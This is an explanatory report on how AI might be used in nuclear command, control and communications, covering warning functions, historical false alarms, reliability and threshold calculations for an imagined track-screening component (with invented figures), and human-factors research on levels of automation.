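# Automation, interface design and the reliability of AI in nuclear command and control

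## Where AI sits in nuclear command and control

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links by which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and directs its forces. Computers have done part of this work since the 1950s, when the United States built its first networks for tracking bombers. Newer programs learn patterns from data, and the most recent can read and write ordinary language. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, finds that all nine nuclear-armed states are investing in military artificial intelligence (AI) while they modernise their nuclear forces. Proposed uses of AI in NC3 include detecting launches, combining intelligence from different sources, planning and protecting communications.

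A component here means one AI system that does one stated job inside NC3. It works alongside a crew, the operators who receive its output and pass it on, question it or reject it. How far a state can rely on the two together depends on the quality of the model, how much of the task the machine does, the displays and procedures between machine and crew, what an attacker does to the component, and how a rival state interprets such an attack.

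### The five functions

The United States documents its NC3 more fully than China or India, as Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, found, and that makes the American system the easiest of the three to describe from outside. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a Pentagon statement of nuclear policy that had no published successor in 2025, gives NC3 five functions. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, lists them:

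- Detection, warning and attack characterisation: finding a launch and working out what is coming, from where and towards what.
- Adaptive nuclear planning: fitting strike options to a crisis as it unfolds, in addition to the plans that staff wrote in advance.
- Presidential decision-making conferencing: connecting the president with advisers and commanders over secure lines.
- Receipt and execution of presidential orders: getting an authentic order to the forces and having them carry it out.
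- Management and direction of nuclear forces: knowing the state of the bombers, missiles and submarines, and moving them.

All five must satisfy what American planners call the always/never rule. The rule requires both positive control, which means that the weapons can always be used exactly as ordered, and negative control, which means that nobody can use them without the president's explicit authorisation. These requirements conflict, because every lock, check and second signature that guards against an unauthorised launch could also delay an authorised one. A component that screens warnings affects both. If it misses an attack, the president may lose the chance to respond in time. If it reports an attack that is not happening, it makes an unwarranted launch more likely.

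### From a heat signature to a launch order

If Russia launched a missile from a silo, American infrared satellites would probably detect it first, from the heat of its burning motor. Software separates the missile's plume from background clutter such as reflected sunlight. Ground radars detect the missile later, once it climbs into their view. Radars at Clear in Alaska, Pituffik in Greenland and Fylingdales in England cover the short routes over the Arctic.

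The radar can check an infrared warning because it works on a different physical principle. Analysts call the rule that such different sensors must confirm a warning "dual phenomenology". A glint of sunlight can fool an infrared detector but returns no radar echo, and a faulty radar receiver produces no heat for an infrared detector to pick up. The Pentagon issued guidance to this effect after false alarms in 1979 and 1980, and its public handbook calls for two independent sources "using different physical principles". Hays notes that the term "dual phenomenology" appears in no unclassified government document.

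The United States has closed southward-facing radars in Texas and Georgia, so a missile arriving from the south could be harder to confirm. If one program merges the satellite and radar data before anyone has looked at either, confirmation also depends on that single program, not only on the two sensors.

When sensors detect a possible attack, officers convene a series of conferences. The early ones assess the warning data. In 1979, when a training tape fed a false attack into the system, the process went no further than a threat assessment conference. If the evidence of an attack grows stronger, a missile attack conference brings in the president, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and US Strategic Command, which directs the nuclear forces. Participants follow a script so that they present facts in order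 and someone records each decision.

The president alone can order nuclear use. He proves his identity with codes from a card that he keeps with him or nearby, and chooses among the options. The command center then turns his choice into a short encrypted order, called an emergency action message, and sends it simultaneously by satellite, ultra-high-frequency radio, and very-low-frequency signals that reach submerged submarines. Two operators at the receiving end must each confirm the order and act on it. Crews can recall a bomber but cannot disable an intercontinental missile after launch.

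In an intercontinental attack, all this may have to happen within 15 to 30 minutes. For submarine-launched missiles, regional missiles and hypersonic weapons, Hays gives only "minutes". The deadline matters most if the president wants to launch before the first warheads land. The president could also wait for the first detonations or until the attack is over, and the United States deliberately leaves unclear which of these options it favours in its plans.

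The shortage of time is the main argument for AI in the warning chain, but it is also used as an argument against it. Hays argues that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer, leaving more time for discussion among more people. He also cites experts who fear that automated aids at this stage would raise the risk of miscalculation. A faster warning gives the president longer to think only if commanders do not respond by moving the decision earlier.

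### Three kinds of software

The word "AI" in this field covers programs that differ a great deal in how they work and in how anyone could check them.

Rule-based automation, the oldest kind, follows conditions that engineers write down. A simplified warning rule might raise an alert if a heat source exceeds a set brightness and climbs along a missile-like path for a set number of seconds. Radars of the late 1950s used automated signal processing to pick possible launches out of cluttered returns, and by the 1970s warning satellites were matching infrared signatures automatically. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), reports that missile early-warning systems still rely on rule-based AI to identify a launch and its trajectory, which human operators then validate. An expert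 system extends this approach by storing specialists' knowledge as facts and rules, which an inference program applies to each case. Hays sees a possible use for such systems in narrow tasks that support leaders' decisions.

In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts a program's internal numbers until its outputs match examples that engineers supply. Deep learning does this with many-layered networks, which handle images and signals especially well. Such models can predict equipment failures from maintenance records and flag unusual activity on a network. More ambitious proposals for NC3 include telling missiles from debris, merging data from many sensors, and rerouting communications under jamming. The US Missile Defense Agency has experimented with such algorithms to pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings.

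Mishra and Reiner note that security planners have historically preferred deterministic systems, in which the same input always gives the same output. A trained network can usually meet that requirement too, but it has no list of conditions that an inspector could read. An inspector can go through a warning rule line by line and find the case that its writer forgot. With a network, the inspector has to find such cases by trying inputs, and there are no real nuclear attacks to test it on.

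Large language models are a branch of deep learning. They learn from very large bodies of text to predict what comes next, which lets them summarise, translate, answer questions and draft plans. In NC3, they would most naturally be used for tasks that involve reading and writing, such as digesting intelligence reports, preparing a briefing for a conference or setting out options. In September 2025, Mishra and Reiner expected that within four or five years groups of cooperating AI programs could generate and compare military courses of action in seconds, though their forecast was about military command in general. In December 2024, the Pentagon announced four pilot projects in generative AI, across 15 uses that range from command and control to software development. Saalman also lists the US national laboratories' use of OpenAI's models under stockpile management and security, which is work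 on the weapons themselves and lies outside the chain from warning to order.

### The public record of use

How much AI is already in place depends on the definition. Mishra and Reiner count rule-based programs, so by their definition AI has long been part of missile warning. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls the existing early-warning systems "semi-automated". Counting only machine learning gives a much smaller role. According to The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (2026), a newspaper account of SIPRI's latest yearbook, AI in nuclear command systems is believed to be limited to support functions such as maintenance and monitoring. No government has published an inventory that would confirm or refute this.

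One American system that comes closer to warning is Pathfinder, a program of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. Mishra and Reiner, citing a March 2021 press report, describe it as merging data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, previously held in separate systems, into a common picture. The press report supports the claim that the program existed and that operators found it faster, but it does not establish how much weight Pathfinder's output would carry in a nuclear warning today.

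US Strategic Command's March 2025 testimony to Congress is the clearest official statement of intentions. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, wrote that the command "will use" AI and machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use. He asked for data scientists and saw opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting such tools in the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that most of the adoption still lay ahead.

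Analysts disagree about how fast AI is coming to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Mishra and Reiner see momentum, and point out that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI. Hays found in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, a 2026 War on the Rocks interview, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judged that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though NC3 cybersecurity was one area where work continued. These accounts can all be true, because official statements have become more favorable to AI in NC3 while money and attention have gone mostly to other uses.

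That may not keep AI out of nuclear warning, because tools the Pentagon buys for other purposes can later be used there. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, was seeking bids for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". The specification, described in Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), calls for software that merges live video, satellite imagery, radar feeds and classified reports into alerts with confidence scores, and displays results within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably two. The output may go to an analyst, to a person supervising an automatic process, or straight to other machines.

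This missile defence project is still at the stage of asking for offers, and the article does not connect it with nuclear command. But its job is nearly the same as the first of the five NC3 functions, and some American radars already serve both missile warning and missile defence. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* goes further, citing contracting records and commanders' remarks to argue that AI is entering systems that predict launches before they happen, and that this could tempt a state to strike first. The records may show what the Pentagon has bought, but the claim that such predictions would reach a nuclear decision is the author's inference.

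Less documentation is available for countries outside the United States. On China, Saalman draws largely on technical journals, press reports and foreign studies, because official papers state principles and give few operational details. She reports that China is thought to be building a layered network of early-warning satellites and radars, and she lists radars and early-warning platforms among the systems thought to use AI for situational awareness. She extends this to Chinese NC3 only conditionally, writing that AI "would ostensibly" help the missile forces sift data. There is even less on India. A 2022 defence ministry report on military AI covers surveillance, command systems and autonomous weapons but does not contain the word "nuclear".

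The best-known case of automation is Russia's Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which the Soviet Union built to get launch orders to the missile forces even if an attack had destroyed the leadership. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, in which two former American officials discuss Perimeter, argues that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not. This is informed commentary about motive, not evidence that Perimeter contains machine learning. In a 2022 working paper that SIPRI quotes, Britain, France and the United States promised to keep human control over decisions on nuclear use. That promise does not specify what software may prepare the information for those decisions.

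Most of the information needed to assess AI in nuclear command and control is secret. The American directives on certifying NC3 systems are classified, as is official information on alert levels. No public source gives a warning algorithm's error rate, the data used to build it, the threshold at which it raises an alert, or how often crews overrule it. Outsiders can therefore describe how an assessment should be done and draw on evidence from aviation, medicine and other fields where people work with automated aids, but they cannot supply these figures.

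### The model, and the model with its crew

Hays lists reliability among the requirements of a modern NC3 system and explains it as performance under stress. Measuring reliability requires a narrower definition, which is the probability that a component, or a component with its crew, does its stated job under stated conditions. This probability changes with the job and the conditions, so a figure given without them means very little. Degradation is a fall in reliability caused by new conditions, faults or an attack.

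An imaginary component that screens missile-warning tracks illustrates the difference between the machine alone and the machine paired with its crew. A track is the path that a computer draws through successive sensor readings of one object. The component takes tracks from infrared satellites and labels each one "attack" or "harmless" (a space launch, a test, debris or a reflection), with a confidence score. A crew at a console sees the label and can accept or overrule it. All the numbers are invented and describe no real system.

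On a trial set of 1,000 tracks, the component labels 990 correctly, so its reliability is 99 per cent. If a tired crew reviewed those labels, overruling 10 of the correct ones and correcting 4 of the 10 wrong ones, the crew and component together would get 980 + 4 = 984 right. That is 98.4 per cent, which is worse than the component alone. A fresher crew that overruled only 2 correct labels and corrected 8 wrong ones would raise the total to 996, or 99.6 per cent.

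In general, let *m* be the share of labels that the component gets right, *u* the share of right labels that the crew overrules, and *c* the share of wrong labels that it catches. The reliability of the pair is then

*R* = *m*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *m*)*c*

and the crew improves on the machine only when (1 − *m*)*c* is larger than *mu*. For a component that is right 99 times in 100, *c* must exceed 99 times *u*. Even a crew that caught every single error would do harm on this measure if it overruled more than one correct label in 99. Putting a person behind a good model is therefore no guarantee of a better result. The measure is crude, since it counts a false alarm and a missed attack as equal mistakes, which no government would do.

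A tired crew that makes a good component less accurate can make a degraded one more accurate. Suppose a rival fields a missile whose motor burns cooler than any in the component's training data, and the component gets only 940 of 1,000 new tracks right. If the crew overrules the component and catches its errors at the same rates as before, the pair gets about 955 right. But that result assumes the crew still catches four errors in ten, even though it has never seen this missile either.

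## Specifying the function and what counts as failure

Before an assessor can measure a component's reliability, somebody has to write down what the component is for. A usable specification gives its job, its inputs, its users, the conditions it must work in, and the outcomes its owners will not accept. For the imaginary component that screens missile-warning tracks, it might run as follows, with figures that are again invented:

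- Job: label each track "attack" or "harmless", with a confidence score, within ten seconds of the fifth satellite reading.
- Inputs: infrared tracks from named satellites, and a list of launches that other states have announced. The component receives no radar data, so the radar can still serve as a separate check.
- Users: the warning crew. No other program may act on the label.
- Operating conditions: every season and sun angle, up to 60 tracks at once, one satellite out of service, and exercises in which simulated tracks pass through the same computers.
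- Unacceptable outcomes: a missed attack, a false alarm, a breakdown that looks like an all-clear, a simulated track that appears as a real one, and a label that changes on its way to another command post.

Even "attack" needs a definition. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles from the Kuril Islands as troop training. Odom (1980), military assistant to the national security adviser, told him in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the projected "fan" of one track included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers convened a threat assessment conference. The sensors had correctly detected a launch, so a component meant to detect launches would have succeeded by reporting it, while one meant to detect attacks would have failed if it had called the launch an attack.

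The assessor also has to decide at which stage of the warning process to count false indications. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), gives figures for the conferences American command posts held to evaluate warnings between January 1979 and June 1980. Officers held 3,703 routine "missile display conferences", nearly seven a day, about harmless detections or changes to the sensors. They held another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Four events led to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference, which would have included the president. The same system therefore produced several false indications a day, four in eighteen months, or none, depending on the stage at which they are counted.

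For the track-screening component, it makes sense to count both the labels the crew sees and the warnings the crew passes on. Somebody also has to keep a log of them. Hart and Goldwater found that until June 1980 nobody recorded how often a computer or communications link sent out false data, and NORAD could only estimate that it happened two or three times a year.

### Two kinds of error

The component gives each track a score between 0 and 1, and its engineers choose the score above which it labels a track "attack". This is the alarm threshold. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 tracks in the trial set are simulated attacks and 950 are harmless. Four possible thresholds might give these invented results:

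| Alarm threshold | Attacks missed, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 99.0% |
| 0.6 | 3 | 3 | 99.4% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 10 | 99.0% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 60 | 94.0% |

Thresholds of 0.9 and 0.3 both give the 99 per cent accuracy of the earlier example, but the component misses a fifth of the attacks at 0.9 and none at 0.3. Accuracy is highest at 0.6, where the component misses three attacks. A program that called every track harmless would be 95 per cent accurate on this set and 100 per cent accurate in a year without an attack. Lowering the threshold reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms, so engineers need a better model or better data to reduce both.

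Error rates also need a unit. If the satellites deliver 100 tracks a day, ten false alarms in 950 tracks come to about one a day. To keep the chance of a false alarm on any day to 1 in 1,000, the component could mislabel only about one harmless track in 100,000.

The designers of the American warning radars faced the same trade-off. According to the Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Force asked in 1957 for a network that would aim for 100 per cent reliability in all weather and also reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Those two goals do not specify how many false alarms to accept to catch one more missile. More than twenty years later, Hart and Goldwater described a continuing problem in balancing the risk of missing launches against that of swamping the system with irrelevant detections.

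### Setting the threshold

Decision theory offers a rule for choosing the threshold. Let *x* be the evidence from the sensors, and let *P*(*A*) and *P*(*H*) be the probabilities, before anyone looks at that evidence, that there is an attack or that everything is harmless. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *L* the cost of a missed attack, each compared with getting that case right. Raising the alarm then has an expected cost of *P*(*H*|*x*)*F*, and staying silent has an expected cost of *P*(*A*|*x*)*L*. The alarm is the cheaper choice when *P*(*A*|*x*)*L* is larger than *P*(*H*|*x*)*F*. With Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, this becomes

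*P*(*x*|*A*) / *P*(*x*|*H*) > [*P*(*H*) / *P*(*A*)] × [*F* / *L*]

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if there is an attack than if there isn't. The right side is the prior odds against an attack, multiplied by the ratio of the two costs. The evidence has to be stronger if attacks are rare, but it can be weaker if missing one would be very harmful.

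This example assumes, purely for illustration, that the probability of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. If a missed attack and a false alarm are equally bad, the evidence must be about 100,000 times more probable in an attack than without one to justify an alarm. That ratio falls to 100 if a missed attack is 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, and rises to a million if a false alarm is ten times worse than a missed attack.

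Nobody has agreed figures for these harms, partly because the harm from a false alarm depends on the action it triggers. A conference takes a few minutes of some officers' time. In 1980, Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, had its bomber crews start their engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Secretary of Defense Harold Brown to President Carter, describes this as a precaution to help the aircraft survive, which SAC took even on data it knew to be ambiguous. Launching a missile is irreversible. One threshold cannot suit all these actions, so the specification should set a separate one for each.

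How much harm results from failing to detect an attack depends on the war plan. If the president intends to launch before enemy warheads land, he loses that option without a warning. If he intends to wait, the warning matters less because submarines at sea can still retaliate. Planning to launch under attack became policy in the late 1970s. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, thought it had weakened an older safeguard, the confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already happened. His view appears in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents on false warnings.

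People disagree about how dangerous even the known false alarms were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the alarms of June 1980 brought the United States nowhere near nuclear war. Huessy, in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim*, uses their report to defend land-based missiles against the charge of being on a hair trigger. But the GAO, Congress's audit office, told a committee in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter in 1979 that there should be no errors in such matters. Taken literally, his standard makes a false alarm infinitely bad, and only a system that never raised an alarm could meet it.

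False alarms and missed attacks also affect each other. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause a real one "to be ignored". If a false alarm today makes a missed attack more likely next year, its harm is greater than the disruption it causes on the day.

### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

Suppose that a satellite system detects 99 per cent of attacks and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm on any day without one. These figures sound good. With a daily attack probability of 1 in 100,000, the probability that an alarm means an attack is

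(0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1 per cent. In 100,000 days, which is about 274 years, one would expect a single attack and around 100 false alarms. The crew would almost always be right to doubt the alarm, even though the sensor is working exactly as its makers promised.

If a radar with the same two figures works independently of the satellites, and both raise the alarm on the same day, the probability of an attack rises to about 91 per cent, which is the numerical case for dual phenomenology. In a million days, about ten attacks would set off both sensors, and chance would produce only one false double alarm.

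The result depends heavily on the two sensors' false alarms being independent. Suppose that one in 100 of the satellites' false alarms has a cause that also sets off the radar, such as a fault in a computer that handles both. The rest coincide with a radar false alarm 1 time in 1,000, so the chance that a false satellite alarm comes with a false radar alarm is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1 per cent. There would then be about 11 false double alarms in a million days instead of one, and the probability that a double alarm means a real attack would fall from 91 to about 47 per cent. Common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats supposedly independent safeguards together, can therefore undo much of the benefit of a second sensor even when it is rare.

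Requiring both sensors to confirm an attack also raises the rate of missed attacks from 1 per cent to almost 2 per cent, because the system misses any attack that either sensor misses.

The prior probability matters just as much, and nobody can measure it. If a crisis raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000 a day, the satellite alarm alone would have about a 50 per cent chance of being real. A crew that takes the same alarm more seriously in a crisis is reasoning correctly, provided that the crisis has made an attack more likely and has not also led to many more exercises and test launches, which can cause false alarms.

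The satellite alarm on its own has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.001, or 990. Under the cost rule, on an ordinary day it justifies only actions for which a missed attack would be at least about 101 times as bad as a false alarm. Starting a bomber's engines may well pass that test, but it is very hard to see how launching a missile could.

### Five false alarms

Governments have dealt with false warnings of nuclear attack since the first long-range radars came into service. The table lists five of the best-known cases.

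| Date | What failed | What exposed the error | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | The Thule radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which passed for a missile threat | The system predicted no impact points | Quickly, though the exact time is unclear |
| 9 November 1979 | Test data appeared on NORAD's live warning display | Satellites and radars were working and showed no attack | Doubts within a minute, rejection in under six |
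| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip put false missile counts into NORAD's messages | Sensors showed nothing, and command posts received different numbers | Doubts within minutes, conference closed after 32 |
| 26 September 1983 | Soviet Oko satellites registered sunlight on high clouds as missiles | The "attack" was too small, and radar did not confirm it | Several minutes |
| 25 January 1995 | Notice of a Norwegian research rocket did not reach Russian radar crews | The rocket flew away from Russia | Minutes |

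Later accounts have exaggerated the 1960 alarm. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, writes that NORAD received signals of a massive Soviet attack with a certainty of 99.9 per cent. The National Security Archive found that staff quickly understood the report to be false, and both NORAD and SAC treated it that way. Even if the 99.9 per cent figure is genuine, an attack could still have been very unlikely, because a machine's confidence score may leave out the prior odds. The case also exposes a gap in the 1957 requirement, which listed meteors and atmospheric phenomena as things to reject but not the moon.

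*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), which forwarded Brown's memo explaining the incident to Carter, gives a detailed official account of the false warning of November 1979. A test scenario had entered the warning computers, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was spurious. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that satellites and radars, which fed them data directly, were running normally and had detected nothing. By then the false warning had already prompted action. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard.

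Press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the false attack came from software that was testing the computers and somehow crossed into the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors refused for lack of money. It is also unclear how quickly the alarm ended. Brown's figure for a firm rejection is under six minutes, but according to a National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the false missiles appeared.

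A few minutes can be most of the time available in such an alarm. On 3 October 1979 a radar mistook a spent rocket body, about to fall out of orbit, for a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Odom received a call at four in the morning. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he describes wondering how to spend the four or five minutes he thought were left.

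Brown had assured Carter that new rules for connecting test computers had eliminated the risk of another such incident, but the next alarms had a different cause. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a device that prepared these messages replaced zeros with 2s at random. On 3 June, SAC's display showed 2 missiles and then 200, and SAC had its crews start their engines within two minutes. The Pentagon's display showed nothing for the first twelve minutes. NORAD's screens stayed clear throughout because their data came by another route, so the people at NORAD could not see what their computers were sending out.

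According to Hart and Goldwater, officers suspected an error early because no sensor had detected a launch, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the command posts were receiving different information. Closing the incident still took half an hour. NORAD then installed a program to catch the fault and, on 6 June, ran the system in the same configuration to reproduce it. The fault came back, the program failed to stop it, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

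Engineers traced the problem to a chip that cost 46 cents. The GAO put the cost of the chip repair, test procedures and test facilities at more than $16 million. NORAD changed the filler message so that it no longer resembled an attack, and added a display of everything it was sending. SAC told its duty officers that, in most conditions, they should compare NORAD's figures with direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

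The Soviet case of 1983 is the least well documented of the three from the later Cold War. Accounts of it rely mainly on the recollections of Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, and General Yuri Votintsev, who made it public in 1998. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, the satellites had only recently entered service. Shortly after midnight, the computers reported one missile from the United States and later four more. Petrov judged the warning false and waited for evidence to confirm it. Accounts differ on whether he told his superiors.

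Petrov's reasoning fits the likelihood-ratio rule. He had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in an American first strike, so a report of five was poor evidence of one. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms usually show only a few, a likelihood ratio of 990 shrinks to about 10. Even with the crisis odds of 1 in 1,000, the probability of an attack would be about 1 per cent. Petrov also noticed that ground radar had picked up nothing. This was weak evidence against an attack at first, because the radar could not detect missiles beyond the horizon, but it grew stronger with every minute in which a real missile should have come into view. His inference still depended on the assumption that an American first strike would be large. A strike on the Soviet leadership with a handful of missiles would have looked very much like the false alarm.

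In 1995 Russian radar detected a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. It resembled a Trident missile fired from a submarine. Norway had announced the launch beforehand, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. By most accounts the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin and activated the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch. Specialists disagree about how close he came to using it. The failure was in how Russia handled information it already had, which is why the example specification includes announced launches among the component's inputs.

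### From old alarms to learned models

None of these warning systems used a model trained on data, so the five cases cannot be used to estimate the error rate of such a model. They do show how much can go wrong outside the part of the system that machine learning would replace. A better classifier could not have caught the faulty chip, which altered messages after the computers had finished analysing the data. It would probably also have failed in November 1979, because engineers had written the test scenario to look like an attack. "Attack" was therefore the correct label, and the mistake was showing the test data on a live display.

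The false alarms caused by moon echoes and sunlit clouds are closer to the track-screening component's task. A model trained on enough examples of either might have learned to reject them. But both warning systems were new, and their builders had no such examples until the alarms occurred, so a learned model would not have been trained on them either.

The way officers discovered these errors is less encouraging for machine learning. In June 1980 the false numbers kept changing and differed between command posts, which made them easier to distrust. A trained model that misclassifies a reflection can produce a steady, plausible label with a high score, and every command post will receive the same one. A crew with no other data has little reason to reject that label, which encourages over-reliance, meaning the acceptance of wrong output. In both 1979 and 1980, officers could compare the warning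 with data directly from the sensors. The specification should therefore count the loss of this separate access to sensor data as a failure, even when every label is correct.

The five cases are also a poor sample for estimating how often false alarms happen or how well crews handle them, because they are the ones that became public. The six-second alarm of 28 May 1980 was unknown outside the government for decades. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alerts. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, warned that the same false alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis. The crews' success in calmer conditions is weak evidence of how they would perform under those conditions.

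No state has ever fired a nuclear missile at another, so there are no missed nuclear attacks to learn from. Hart and Goldwater saw this difficulty in 1980. They praised the officers for recognising false data but noticed an air of confusion afterwards, and asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come just before it.

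## Choosing how much to automate

The specification for the track-screening component requires the component's labels to go to a crew and bars other programs from acting on them. That rule is a decision about how much to automate. The same model could do less, by sorting the tracks and leaving the crew to label them, or more, by calling a conference itself. Its accuracy would be the same in each version, but the crew's job and the harm from a wrong answer would change.

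### Stages and levels

Human-factors researchers often describe these choices with the scheme in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting. Designers choose a level of automation for each stage, from fully manual to fully automatic. At a low level of the decision stage, the machine offers a list of options. At a higher level it picks one and carries it out unless a person vetoes it, and at the highest it decides without human input. One stage can be far more automated than another. For example, a doctor may receive a fully automated diagnosis and still choose the treatment herself.

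Lecture slides hosted by NASA give the example of an aid that helps pilots avoid collisions. To help with assessment, the aid can display all the nearby aircraft or only the one most likely to be a threat. To help with the decision, it can offer a choice, such as climbing or turning left, or tell the pilot to climb.

The track-screening component could take at least five forms, all imaginary:

| Version | What the component does | What the crew still does |
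|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Puts the most unusual tracks at the top of the screen | Works out what each track is, checks the radar, passes on warnings |
| Labelling | Marks each track "attack" or "harmless", with a score | Decides whether to believe the label, checks the radar, passes on warnings |
| Recommending | Proposes a threat assessment conference | Approves or rejects the proposal |
| Acting unless stopped | Calls the conference after 30 seconds | Has 30 seconds to find a reason to object |
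| Acting alone | Calls the conference at once | Corrects the warning afterwards, if it was wrong |

The labelling version is the one in the specification. Each row below it has a higher degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes on later stages, more stages or a higher level within a stage. These criteria rank some designs without measuring the differences between them, and they can't rank others. For example, no existing scale can be used to compare a program that automates a lot of the first stage with one that automates a little of the third. The first program might hide every track except the one it rates most dangerous, while the second might show everything and then suggest a conference.

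The level of automation also determines what happens when the crew doesn't answer in time. Suppose the component raises 60 alarms, 50 for real attacks and 10 false, and the crew manages to review 80 per cent of each. Among the alarms it reviews, the crew recognises every real attack and rejects three out of four false alarms. If a warning needs the crew's consent, 40 real warnings and 2 false ones go out, and 10 attacks go unreported. If warnings go out unless the crew vetoes them, all 50 real ones go out, along with 4 false ones. Requiring consent reduces false warnings but misses more attacks than allowing only a veto, so the owners should choose between them using the same relative weight they gave these two errors when setting the alarm threshold.

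### What happens when the machine fails

Automation usually improves results under routine conditions. In the experiment reported in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, people identified a larger share of their targets when automated agents acted with their consent or subject to their veto than when people worked manually.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance but worsens performance after the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis that statistically pooled the results of 18 earlier experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task, in fields such as aviation and process control.

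Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment twice, once by degree of automation and once by how well people performed. It treated two conditions as tied on performance if the difference between them was not statistically significant. Kendall's tau measures how closely the two rankings agree. It is +1 if they match perfectly, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. If people performed better with medium and high automation than with manual work, but medium and high tied, tau would be 0.82.

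| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing what the system is currently doing. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* describes the usual theory that people who have lost this awareness take over more slowly or less accurately. Results varied considerably around the averages, with four of the 11 experiments finding no effect on awareness and two finding that it improved. Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect, so a slight but statistically significant drop in performance gets the same rank as a disastrous one.

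The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments that compared help with analysis to help with choosing an action, with a tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The meta-analysis therefore advised designers to keep people involved in choosing actions wherever they might have to take over. In the track-screening example, the automation would provide labels but not recommendations. But the −0.90 is thin support for a rule about nuclear warning, because it appears to come from only two experiments. The other four seem not to have measured performance after a breakdown.

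Most of the participants were students, and only three of the 18 experiments used experts. "Breakdown" meant only that the automation stopped and people had to do the task by hand. A component that mislabels a reflection as an attack keeps working, and the crew gets no signal to take over. The meta-analysis counted cases in which people followed wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, and its findings on situation awareness were weaker.

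Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the idea on licensed crews, who carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant with different degrees of automation. The crews' situation awareness rose as automation increased, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

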